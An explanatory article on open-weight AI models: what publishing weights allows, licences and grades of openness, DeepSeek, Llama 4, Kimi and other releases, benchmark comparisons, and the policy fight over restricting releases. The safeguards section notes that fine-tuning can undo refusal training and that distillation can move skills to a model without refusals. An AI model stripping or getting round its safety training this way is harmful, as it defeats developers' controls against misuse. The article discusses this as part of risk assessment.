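# Open-weight AI models near the frontier: who releases them, why, and what it means for dangerous capabilities

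## What releasing a model's weights means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model only through an app or a programming interface (an API). OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on closed models. Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China have published the weights of leading models, as have Meta in the United States and Mistral in France. The strongest open-weight models are months behind the strongest closed ones. As models have become better at tasks such as breaking into computer networks, governments and developers have come to disagree about whether releasing weights needs limits.

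### What is in the download

A language model computes each word of its answer through a long series of multiplications and additions. Engineers choose the order of these operations, which is called the model's architecture. The weights are the multipliers, and no single weight holds a fact or a rule. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the output comes close to what the developer wants.

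In practice, the weights are a set of very large files. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026 and reports in *Kimi K3* that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (nearly all of them weights). At four bits each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

Someone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines. They then don't have to send prompts outside their organisation, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues consider particularly important in healthcare and finance (*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, 2024). They can also observe the model's internal calculations, which some research into how models work depends on. They can fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. They can shrink it by rounding the weights more coarsely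 (quantisation) or deleting the least useful ones (pruning). They can also merge it with a related model by combining the two sets of weights. They can then share the modified model or sell access to it. On the day K3's weights came out, Willison counted seven providers offering it on the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them charging the same as Moonshot.

Running a model as large as K3 takes powerful hardware. K3 has a "mixture-of-experts" design: for each token (a word or piece of a word) it uses only 16 of its 896 expert blocks, so only 104 billion parameters are active. This saves computation but little memory, because the next token may need different experts. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the B200 type. Hyperstack, a company that rents out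 chips, got it working on 32 older H100s at $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day, which is affordable for a company but steep for a hobbyist. By contrast, iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* points out that gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, runs offline on a suitably equipped Mac. Small models also improve quickly. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports an August 2025 finding that models which fit on consumer graphics chips match the frontier, the level of the most capable models at a given date, within a year or less.

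In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that the largest models require so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. They add that one professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered copy, which people without those skills can then download. Those people still need the hardware to run it, or a host willing to run it for them.

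### Grades of openness

There are degrees of openness between a closed model and a fully open one, and they depend largely on the licence. Kimi K3's licence lets people use, modify and sell copies of the model. However, a business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. The terms for Kimi K2, a year earlier, were looser and only required very large commercial users to display the model's name. Z.ai has also tightened its terms. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.2 was released under the MIT licence, and noze's *GLM-5.3* describes the successor's licence as close to MIT except for one clause that takes effect above $10 billion.

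MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive licences borrowed from ordinary software. Anyone may use, change and sell the material if they keep the legal notices and meet a few similar formalities. A model under either licence is about as open as releasing weights alone can make it.

Open-source AI is a stricter standard than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI based on the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data. Data that the developer cannot share may stay private, but the description must be detailed enough that a skilled person could build "a substantially equivalent system". Hardly any well-known model qualifies. Mozilla's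 *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none that came with the required information about the training data.

Olmo, from the research institute Ai2, is an exception. *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (Open Source Initiative, 2026) describes an experiment that would be impossible with weights alone, in which researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and followed how the model memorised and forgot it. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, since the company releases much of the data but not all of it (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026).

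People still use these terms loosely. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) calls a model "fully open" if its licence is one the Open Source Initiative has approved for software, whether or not the developer releases the training data. This definition has some merit, because people who want to change a model almost always fine-tune its weights rather than retrain it from scratch. Moonshot avoids the dispute by calling K3 "open weight".

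These distinctions matter a good deal to companies and researchers but much less for misuse because, as Kapoor and colleagues observe, restrictions on use are hard to enforce once the weights are released, and malicious users can ignore them.

### Which safeguards survive the download

Developers of closed models rely on several layers of protection, most of which work only while the developer controls users' access to the model.

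| Safeguard | What the developer does | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Looks for signs of abuse in how people use the model | The developer cannot see use on other people's machines |
| Classifiers | Runs separate programs that screen requests and answers | Whoever runs the model can leave them out |
| Account bans | Shuts out abusive users | There is no account to close |
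| Withdrawal | Switches the model off | Existing copies keep working |
| Updates | Fixes a flaw for every user at once | The fix reaches only those who install it |
| Refusal training | Trains the model to decline harmful requests | Stays in the weights, but fine-tuning can remove it |
| Data filtering | Removes hazardous material before training | Stays in the weights and is harder to undo |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, makes the same distinction. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists monitoring, classifiers and bans as measures that require control over access, and says refusal training is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. Releasing weights also makes labels on AI-generated content less reliable, because a company that serves a model through an API can watermark all of the model's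 output, but someone running it privately can skip that step.

Some control is still possible through the companies that host open-weight models. Most people will never own the hardware to run a model like K3, and a company that rents out access to it knows which model it is running. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange monitoring with these hosts. This would depend on the hosts' cooperation and would not cover copies on private machines. Researchers have also weakened the safety training of closed models by fine-tuning them through APIs that some developers offer to customers.

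A model trained to refuse may still contain dangerous knowledge, which a downloader can reach by undoing the refusal training. If data filtering kept the model from learning the material, the downloader has to teach it. Tse and colleagues rate filtering as one of the most durable defences now available for open weights. However, a user can still supply the missing information in a document or through a search tool, and the model can then reason with it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot tried filtering with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, by removing hacking data before it released the weights. A later section reports tests of how well both methods withstand a determined attacker.

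### Why publication is permanent

A developer who regrets a release can ask the sites that distribute the files to take them down. That stops new downloads from those sites, but anyone who already has a copy can still share it over a peer-to-peer network, where users exchange files directly. A release therefore cannot be undone, while a company that keeps its model closed can still release it later.

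The permanence of released weights can benefit users. Developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, which leaves scientists unable to repeat their experiments, while a downloaded model stays the same. Permanence also changes what a developer has to assess before release. Tse and colleagues argue that it should assess the most dangerous thing a capable outsider could make from the weights, rather than the model as it behaves on release day. Fine-tuning methods invented later will also work on today's files.

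Meta was the first large company to learn how little control it has over a model's weights after releasing them. It released LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access, and by March copies were spreading beyond them. Kapoor and colleagues cite this as proof that limits on who may hold weights are hard to enforce. In July Meta published Llama 2 for general use. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis calls its 70-billion-parameter version the first open model to approach the frontier. Training the Llama 2 series took 3.3 million hours of chip time, which Kapoor and colleagues estimate cost about $6 million. In September the French start-up Mistral released Mistral 7B, which had a tenth as many parameters as the largest Llama 2. Llama 3.1 followed in July 2024, according to Lambert. Its biggest version had 405 billion parameters, about a seventh as many as Kimi K3.

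### Distillation

Developers can also transfer abilities from one model to another without copying weights, through distillation. This means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger one (the teacher). The developer sends the teacher many prompts, collects the answers and trains the student to reproduce them. A developer who has the teacher's weights can also record the probability the teacher computes for every possible next token, which carries more information than the one token it outputs.

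One use of distillation is to compress a model into a smaller one. When K3 came out, Notebookcheck (2026) hoped that a distilled version would run on well-equipped home computers. Distillation can also get around safeguards by transferring a model's skills to a student that has had no refusal training. Because distillation needs only the teacher's answers, anyone with API access can distill a closed model, which is one proposed explanation for the small lag between open-weight and closed models.

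### Marginal risk

Almost any capable model could help someone do harm, and so could a search engine. Much of the argument over open weights therefore concerns marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Kapoor and colleagues set out a procedure for estimating it, adapted from computer security. One of their own cases, sexual images that someone fakes of a real person without consent, shows how it works:

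1. **Name the threat.** Who would do what, and with what resources? Here the offenders are mostly individuals, some working together online, who target people they know or public figures.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** Photoshop had long made such images possible, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them using older techniques.
3. **Establish the existing defences.** Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit coordinates the removals.
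4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Open image models let people with no editing skill produce pictures of a specific person. Incidents had already harmed real victims.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.** Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can call them back. Action against versions built for this purpose is feasible.

The sixth step is to state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the other five. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk in this case was considerable. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their steps and found six of them incomplete. In their view, this meant that those studies could not show on their own that open models had added to the danger, not that the studies were wrong.

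In February 2024, the same procedure gave a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new models too. That result explicitly depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and on improvements in the models not dramatically shifting the balance between attack and defence. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, have since shown some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has measured. The marginal risk has to be reassessed for models of that strength.

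The procedure's designers acknowledge its limits. It does not weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot settle whether to release a model, and it does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The result also depends heavily on the baseline. A new open-weight model may add a great deal of risk compared with a web search but almost none compared with a slightly weaker model released a few months earlier. Each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues, who use marginal risk to decide how much testing a release needs, warn that small increases can compound even when each looks acceptable by itself, and they advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

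## The leading open-weight models from DeepSeek V3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Most of the important open-weight models came from Meta and Mistral until the middle of 2024, and most have come from China since then. Lambert lists seven key releases between February 2023 and July 2024, six of them from those two companies. Of the eleven listed between December 2024 and August 2026, ten are Chinese and one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is American. Any such list involves judgement, and this one leaves out both Llama 4 and DeepSeek V4, but few releases improve on the best earlier open-weight model. The blogger yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, tracked 324 open-weight models up to GLM-5.2 and found that 23 beat every earlier one on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score.

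The table gives the size and licence of ten of the main releases. Memory use depends on the total parameters, and computation depends on the active ones.

| Model | Developer | Weights public | Total / active parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek, China | December 2024 | 671 billion / 37 billion | DeepSeek's own, with limits on use |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | 671 billion / 37 billion | MIT |
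| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta, US | April 2025 | 400 billion / 17 billion | Meta's own |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI, China | July 2025 | 1 trillion / 32 billion | MIT with an added clause |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 117 billion / 5.1 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai, China | February 2026 | 744 billion / 40 billion | MIT |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | MIT |
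| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | Moonshot's own |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | Moonshot's own |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion / 55 billion | Amazon's own |

### DeepSeek V3 and the mixture of experts

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, released V3 in late December 2024. Every model in the table shares V3's basic design, the mixture of experts.

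A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block transforms the result. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward block in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single large block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small component called the router chooses a few of them for each token.

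In V3, most layers have 256 of these experts plus one shared expert that processes every token. The router scores all 256 according to how well they fit the token, which at this point is a long list of numbers, *u*. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores and rescales those scores so that they add up to one. The layer then computes

*output = u + S(u) + g₁E₁(u) + g₂E₂(u) + … + g₈E₈(u)*

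where *S* is the shared expert, *E₁* to *E₈* are the chosen experts and *g₁* to *g₈* are their rescaled scores. The other 248 experts do no work for that token. As *Assembly of Experts* (2025) points out, V3 therefore uses only about an eighteenth of its parameters at a time.

The router chooses experts anew for every token in every layer, and nothing in the training assigns an expert to a subject. People often describe the experts as specialists in subjects such as mathematics or programming, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) uses this description as a simplification.

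Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts. The rarely used experts then learn little, and the chips that hold the popular ones become a bottleneck. Earlier developers added a penalty to the training objective for uneven use, which could make the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router selects. After each training step, the bonus goes down for overloaded experts and up for underused ones.

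Google had used the same design for translation in 2020, and Mistral's Mixtral, from December 2023, used it with 46.7 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* concludes that V3's architecture was not a surprise. DeepSeek's contribution was to make the design much sparser and combine it with other savings. It did much of the arithmetic with eight-bit numbers instead of the usual sixteen-bit ones, compressed the data that attention stores about earlier tokens, and trained the model to predict more than one token ahead.

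### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, using 2.788 million hours of chip time, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). It ran 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips to comply with US export rules, for a little under two months. The main training run took 2.664 million hours of chip time. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours, and the final stage, which turned it into a usable assistant, took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, which puts the total cost of the chip time at $5.576 million.

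DeepSeek stated that this figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and the trial runs that tested architectures, algorithms and data. It nevertheless became famous as the cost of building a frontier model. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of acquiring data. DeepSeek owned its chips, so the figure uses a rental price instead of the much larger amount it had already spent on buying them. The figure also excludes the cost of an early R1 model that generated reasoning examples for V3's last training stage.

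*LLMs4All* (2025) compares the cost with estimates of $50–100 million for GPT-4, but the first figure is a developer's calculation for one run, and the second comes from outsiders' guesses about a model trained more than two years earlier. Chip time is a better basis for comparison. Meta reported 30.8 million hours for the largest Llama 3.1 on H100s, the unrestricted version of the chip DeepSeek used. V3 took less than a tenth of that and was the better model. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), its base version beat Llama 3.1 on most tests, especially in mathematics and programming, although Llama had 11 times as many active parameters. So DeepSeek did train more efficiently, even if $5.6 million would not have been enough to start a rival company.

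V3's standing against closed models depends on the test. In DeepSeek's results, V3 was level with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were then among the best models available. Using the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb matches it with Claude 3 Opus, an older and weaker model.

### What R1 added

DeepSeek R1, released on 20 January 2025, has the same architecture and size as V3 but was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had shown with o1 in September 2024 that this greatly improves results in mathematics and programming, but it had not explained how it trained o1 and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek published both a training method and R1's weights.

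The method is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek first tried it on the base version of V3 without showing the model any worked examples, and called the result R1-Zero. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. A program then gives each answer a reward *r*, mainly for being correct (a mathematical result matches the known one, or a piece of code passes its tests). Each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of its group:

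*advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group*

Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If three of four answers are wrong, training strongly reinforces the correct one. If all four are right, the model learns nothing from the problem. The usual approach was to train a second large model to judge the answers. DeepSeek avoids this by comparing answers within a group.

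R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71% during training. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to go back over its own steps, although DeepSeek had rewarded neither directly. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek therefore started R1's training with a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 selected answers, and then applied reinforcement learning again. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2% for o1.

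DeepSeek later put the cost of this additional training at $294,000, again counting only chip rental. A developer who already had a strong base model could add reasoning quite cheaply, and after January 2025 anyone could download such a base model. DeepSeek also used R1's answers to train six smaller models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters and built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The MIT licence explicitly allowed others to do the same. Investors were alarmed, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January.

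Others soon built on the weights. *Assembly of Experts* describes "Chimera" models made by combining the weights of R1 with those of a March 2025 update to V3, without further training.

### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, ten weeks after R1. It had used dense designs for all earlier Llama models and now switched to a mixture of experts. It published two models, which accept images as well as text:

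- **Scout** has 109 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and 16 experts. Meta advertised a context window of 10 million tokens (the amount of text a model can take in at once), though it had trained the model on texts of at most 256,000 tokens.
- **Maverick** has 400 billion parameters, also with 17 billion active, and 128 experts. Meta's results put it ahead of GPT-4o and roughly level with DeepSeek V3 in reasoning and programming, with less than half as many active parameters.

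Meta also announced Behemoth, a model still in training, with nearly 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active. Meta had used it as a teacher for the other two through distillation. According to Meta, Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several mathematics and science tests, but nobody outside the company could check this because Meta never released the model.

Llama 4's licence is much stricter than the MIT licence. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs Meta's permission to use it, which Meta can refuse. Anyone who distributes the model must display "Built with Llama", and the names of models derived from it must begin with "Llama". People who live in the European Union and companies based there get no rights to the Llama 4 models themselves, but they may use products that others have built on them.

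People now remember the launch mostly for a dispute about a leaderboard. The website LMArena rates models by having visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for Maverick, which placed it second, and noted in the announcement that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". Users who downloaded Maverick noticed that it behaved differently from the version on the site, which wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis.

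LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the match-ups and said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena also changed its rules and added the public version of Maverick, which ranked around 32nd. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

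A leaderboard score describes the version submitted, which may differ from the one people can download. Maverick was capable for its running cost, but it lacked a reasoning mode, which R1 already had, and it did not improve on the best open-weight models.

### From Kimi K2 to GLM-5.2

Several more companies released leading open-weight models in 2025. Alibaba released the Qwen3 family in April, the largest with 235 billion parameters. In July Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released Kimi K2, the first of these models with a trillion parameters. Moonshot trained it mainly to act as an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Z.ai released GLM-4.5 the same month for a similar purpose.

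On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger version has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active. OpenAI stored most of the weights at about four bits each so that this version fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. According to OpenAI, the larger version came close to o4-mini, one of its smaller closed reasoning models, on the main reasoning tests. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5, a much stronger closed model. American companies that preferred not to use a Chinese model now had a good American alternative with a permissive licence, but the most capable open-weight models were still Chinese.

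DeepSeek V4 Pro followed on 24 April 2026. It took the record for size from Moonshot, which regained it three months later. yaroslavvb puts V4 Pro level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, the closest any open-weight model had come to the frontier by that measure. Readers discussing *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that compares models by a different method, were less impressed and placed V4 Pro beside Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from November 2025.

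GLM-5.2 came out in June and matched GPT-5.4 on the index, but its abilities were uneven. In test results that Moonshot AI later published, GLM-5.2 slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on FrontierSWE, a programming benchmark. On SWE Marathon, which consists of long programming tasks, it scored 13 against 40 for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5, also a closed model, scored only 14.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 through its apps and API on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Lv (2026) writes in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that a technical report and some of the training software came out the same day.

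K3 is almost three times the size of K2. Moonshot estimates that changes in design and training also made it about 2.5 times as efficient, in the sense of getting more capability from the same amount of computation. Two of the changes concern how information moves through the model:

- **Kimi Delta Attention.** Ordinary attention compares each token with all earlier ones, which becomes expensive in long texts. In many of K3's layers, the model instead keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each token. Other layers still use a form of ordinary attention. K3 can take in a million tokens.
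- **Attention Residuals.** In most models each layer adds its output to a running total, so the work of early layers gets diluted. K3 can give more weight to the outputs of particular earlier layers when a later layer needs them.

In the later stages of training, Moonshot also rounded the model's weights to four bits so that the compact version people download would lose little accuracy.

Moonshot AI said that K3 trailed the two strongest closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the difference was noticeable in use. It also warned that K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are unclear. In Moonshot's published results, K3 beat GLM-5.2 on all eight programming tests and every closed model on two of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 and Fable 5 scored 53.3.

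The models in these comparisons were not all tested in the same way. Moonshot ran K3 on several tests with its own agent software and took many of the other scores from public leaderboards. Fable 5 also declined some requests under its usage policy, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answered those instead. Independent results were still similar. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index at launch, behind two closed models. According to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places by 1 September, and open models held the next four.

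### The autumn releases

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It drew attention mainly for its cybersecurity results, which a later section covers. In late October, as The Next Web reported, Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. Thinking Machines, the start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, also publishes weights, under the name Inkling.

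Kimi K3.1 Pro became available through Moonshot's API on 23 October, and the weights followed on 4 November, again less than two weeks later. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training after the initial stage, rather than a larger model. Apart from the filtering of hacking data that Constantin reports, the main change was reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, which extended the approach DeepSeek had made public with R1.

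K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index on the day of its API launch. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53, and no open-weight model had done so well against the frontier before. K3 had scored 57 in July, but that does not make it the better model, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in the index from time to time. K3.1 Pro was half the price of Opus 5.5. Huawei announced that its AI chips could run the model, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), which gives Chinese companies a way to use it without Nvidia's hardware.

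Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) gives its size as 1.1 trillion parameters. The download page for Amazon's *Ergo* shows 598 billion, probably because Amazon packed most of the weights in pairs and the site automatically counts each pair as one. Amazon designed Ergo for programming and office work and optimised it for its own chips.

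Alongside Ergo, Amazon (2026) published a large comparison of open-weight and closed models. Amazon ran most of the tests itself and took the remaining scores from public leaderboards. DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0 are public tests of programming and command-line work, respectively. The last two columns show results from Amazon's private benchmark. Its tasks come from Amazon's businesses, and Amazon kept them out of Ergo's training data. All scores are out of 100.

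| Model | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AI SWE (private) | Ultra Long Horizon (private) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight** | | | | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 77.9 | 63.3 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| Ergo | 74.2 | 46.2 | 65.4 | 20.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 69.5 | 36.9 | 44.3 | 9.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 67.3 | 12.9 | 51.3 | 6.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 59.1 | 30.1 | 39.4 | 7.5 |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 56.6 | 5.1 | 28.1 | 1.2 |
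| **Closed** | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 75.2 | 65.2 | 78.7 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3 | 65.2 | 85.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2 | 58.3 | 80.8 | 44.9 |

K3.1 Pro outscores all three closed models on DeepSWE but is well behind them on Amazon's private tasks. On the longest of those tasks, even the weakest closed model scores more than three times as high. Amazon measured 63.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, close to the 65.7% Moonshot had reported, so Moonshot did not exaggerate its public results. The gap is more likely to exist because developers can tune their models to well-known tests, or because the test problems end up in training data. Neither is possible with tasks the developers have never seen. Long tasks also give a model more chances to make a mistake it can't recover from.

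Amazon's private tests may favour Ergo, which beat the other open-weight models on all three of them but on only one of the nine public tests. Amazon has no obvious reason to favour its closed competitors, though, so their lead over K3.1 Pro on the private tests is harder to dismiss. That lead does not extend to every kind of work. On GDPval, which tests professional tasks such as reports and spreadsheets, K3.1 Pro scored 89.0, between GPT-6 Astra at 87.5 and Opus 5.5 at 90.8.

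### Who leads now

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which uses a common scale to compare scores from different years. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, and Ergo, the best American one, had 323. Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model available to the public, had 368. A closed model had reached K3.1 Pro's level about three months earlier and Ergo's about six months earlier.

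China is therefore ahead, and Moonshot leads within China. Z.ai is its closest Chinese rival in Amazon's comparison, which does not include DeepSeek or Alibaba. Alibaba, like Meta, keeps some of its strongest models closed, for reasons discussed in a later section. Among American developers, Thinking Machines comes nearest to Amazon on most of the tests, with a model called "Small". Mistral is the only European company in the comparison. Mistral Large 4 has about as many parameters as Ergo but scored lower on all four tests in the table.

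## The case for releasing weights

Kimi K3 prompted the fullest public defence of open weights so far, an open letter to American policymakers. On 20 July 2026, four days after K3 appeared in Moonshot's apps, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration were reviving efforts to push Chinese open-weight models out of the American market. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped both plans, but some of those officials had since left.

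That week, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. Nearly 200 start-ups asked the White House not to restrict open models. The letter came out a day later.

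### The letter and its signatories

Twenty-five companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) when it appeared on 24 July. They included Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Mistral, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Amazon and SpaceX signed later, and the list has grown to about 270 names.

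Anthropic has not signed the letter. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days after the letter that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. The next section covers his argument.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X, writing that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models" (Lichtenberg, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, 2026). He had made the same argument at an Nvidia conference in March. Briski gives the reasoning in *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*: every industry has its own data and ways of working, so most will need several models, some general and some specialised. Huang resigned in November (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, Associated Press, 2026), but Nvidia's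 board reinstated him on 23 November (*Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO after US government input*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

The signatories do not mention China. The Chinese commentary *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* ("An open letter that never mentions Chinese AI", 虎嗅网, 2026) argues that they were defending their own interests, because many American start-ups depend on cheap Chinese models and would struggle to pay for closed ones. It also found some double counting, because Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator each signed alongside the American Innovators Network, a lobby group they set up.

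Most of the original signatories stood to gain from open models. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, and Meta and Mistral publish weights themselves. Support from OpenAI and Google is more surprising because they earn their AI revenue mainly from closed models, but signing required little of them, since no signatory promised in the letter to release anything.

### Access, cost and competition

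The signatories first argue that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced open-weight model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. This assumes that most work doesn't need the best model. If so, an organisation can run a cheap, specialised model for routine jobs and pay for a closed one when a problem is hard enough. Amazon's tests partly support the assumption: Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as closed models on reports and spreadsheets but much worse on long programming tasks.

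The argument also depends on someone continuing to pay for training and then giving away the result. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained why his company would do so in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay that accompanied Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Meta did not sell access to models, so publishing one did not undercut its revenue, and the company would benefit if outside developers improved the tools around Llama. He estimated that developers could run the largest Llama 3.1 for about half the price of a closed model such as GPT-4o. Moonshot, by contrast, sells access to the models it publishes.

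Another argument for releasing weights is that it increases competition. When several companies can host the same model, a customer who dislikes one host's prices can move to another without changing models. The signatories expect this rivalry to spread to chips, cloud services and applications, and to keep the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". This only works if open-weight models are good enough that customers would switch to them, and if the licence lets hosts compete. K3's licence partly prevents that, because larger hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

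Zuckerberg also wanted to keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* goes further, arguing that a lasting gap between open and closed models would leave users dependent on a handful of firms, and that openness should therefore be the default even at the frontier. A later section examines the evidence on concentration.

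### Control over data and models

A company that builds its business on someone else's closed model depends on that developer's prices, rules and decisions about which versions to retire. With open weights, it can keep its data in-house, adapt the model and keep using it as long as it likes. Meta has depended on Apple in a similar way, and Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing* reports that Meta's frustration with building apps under Apple's rules was a major reason for Zuckerberg's support of open AI.

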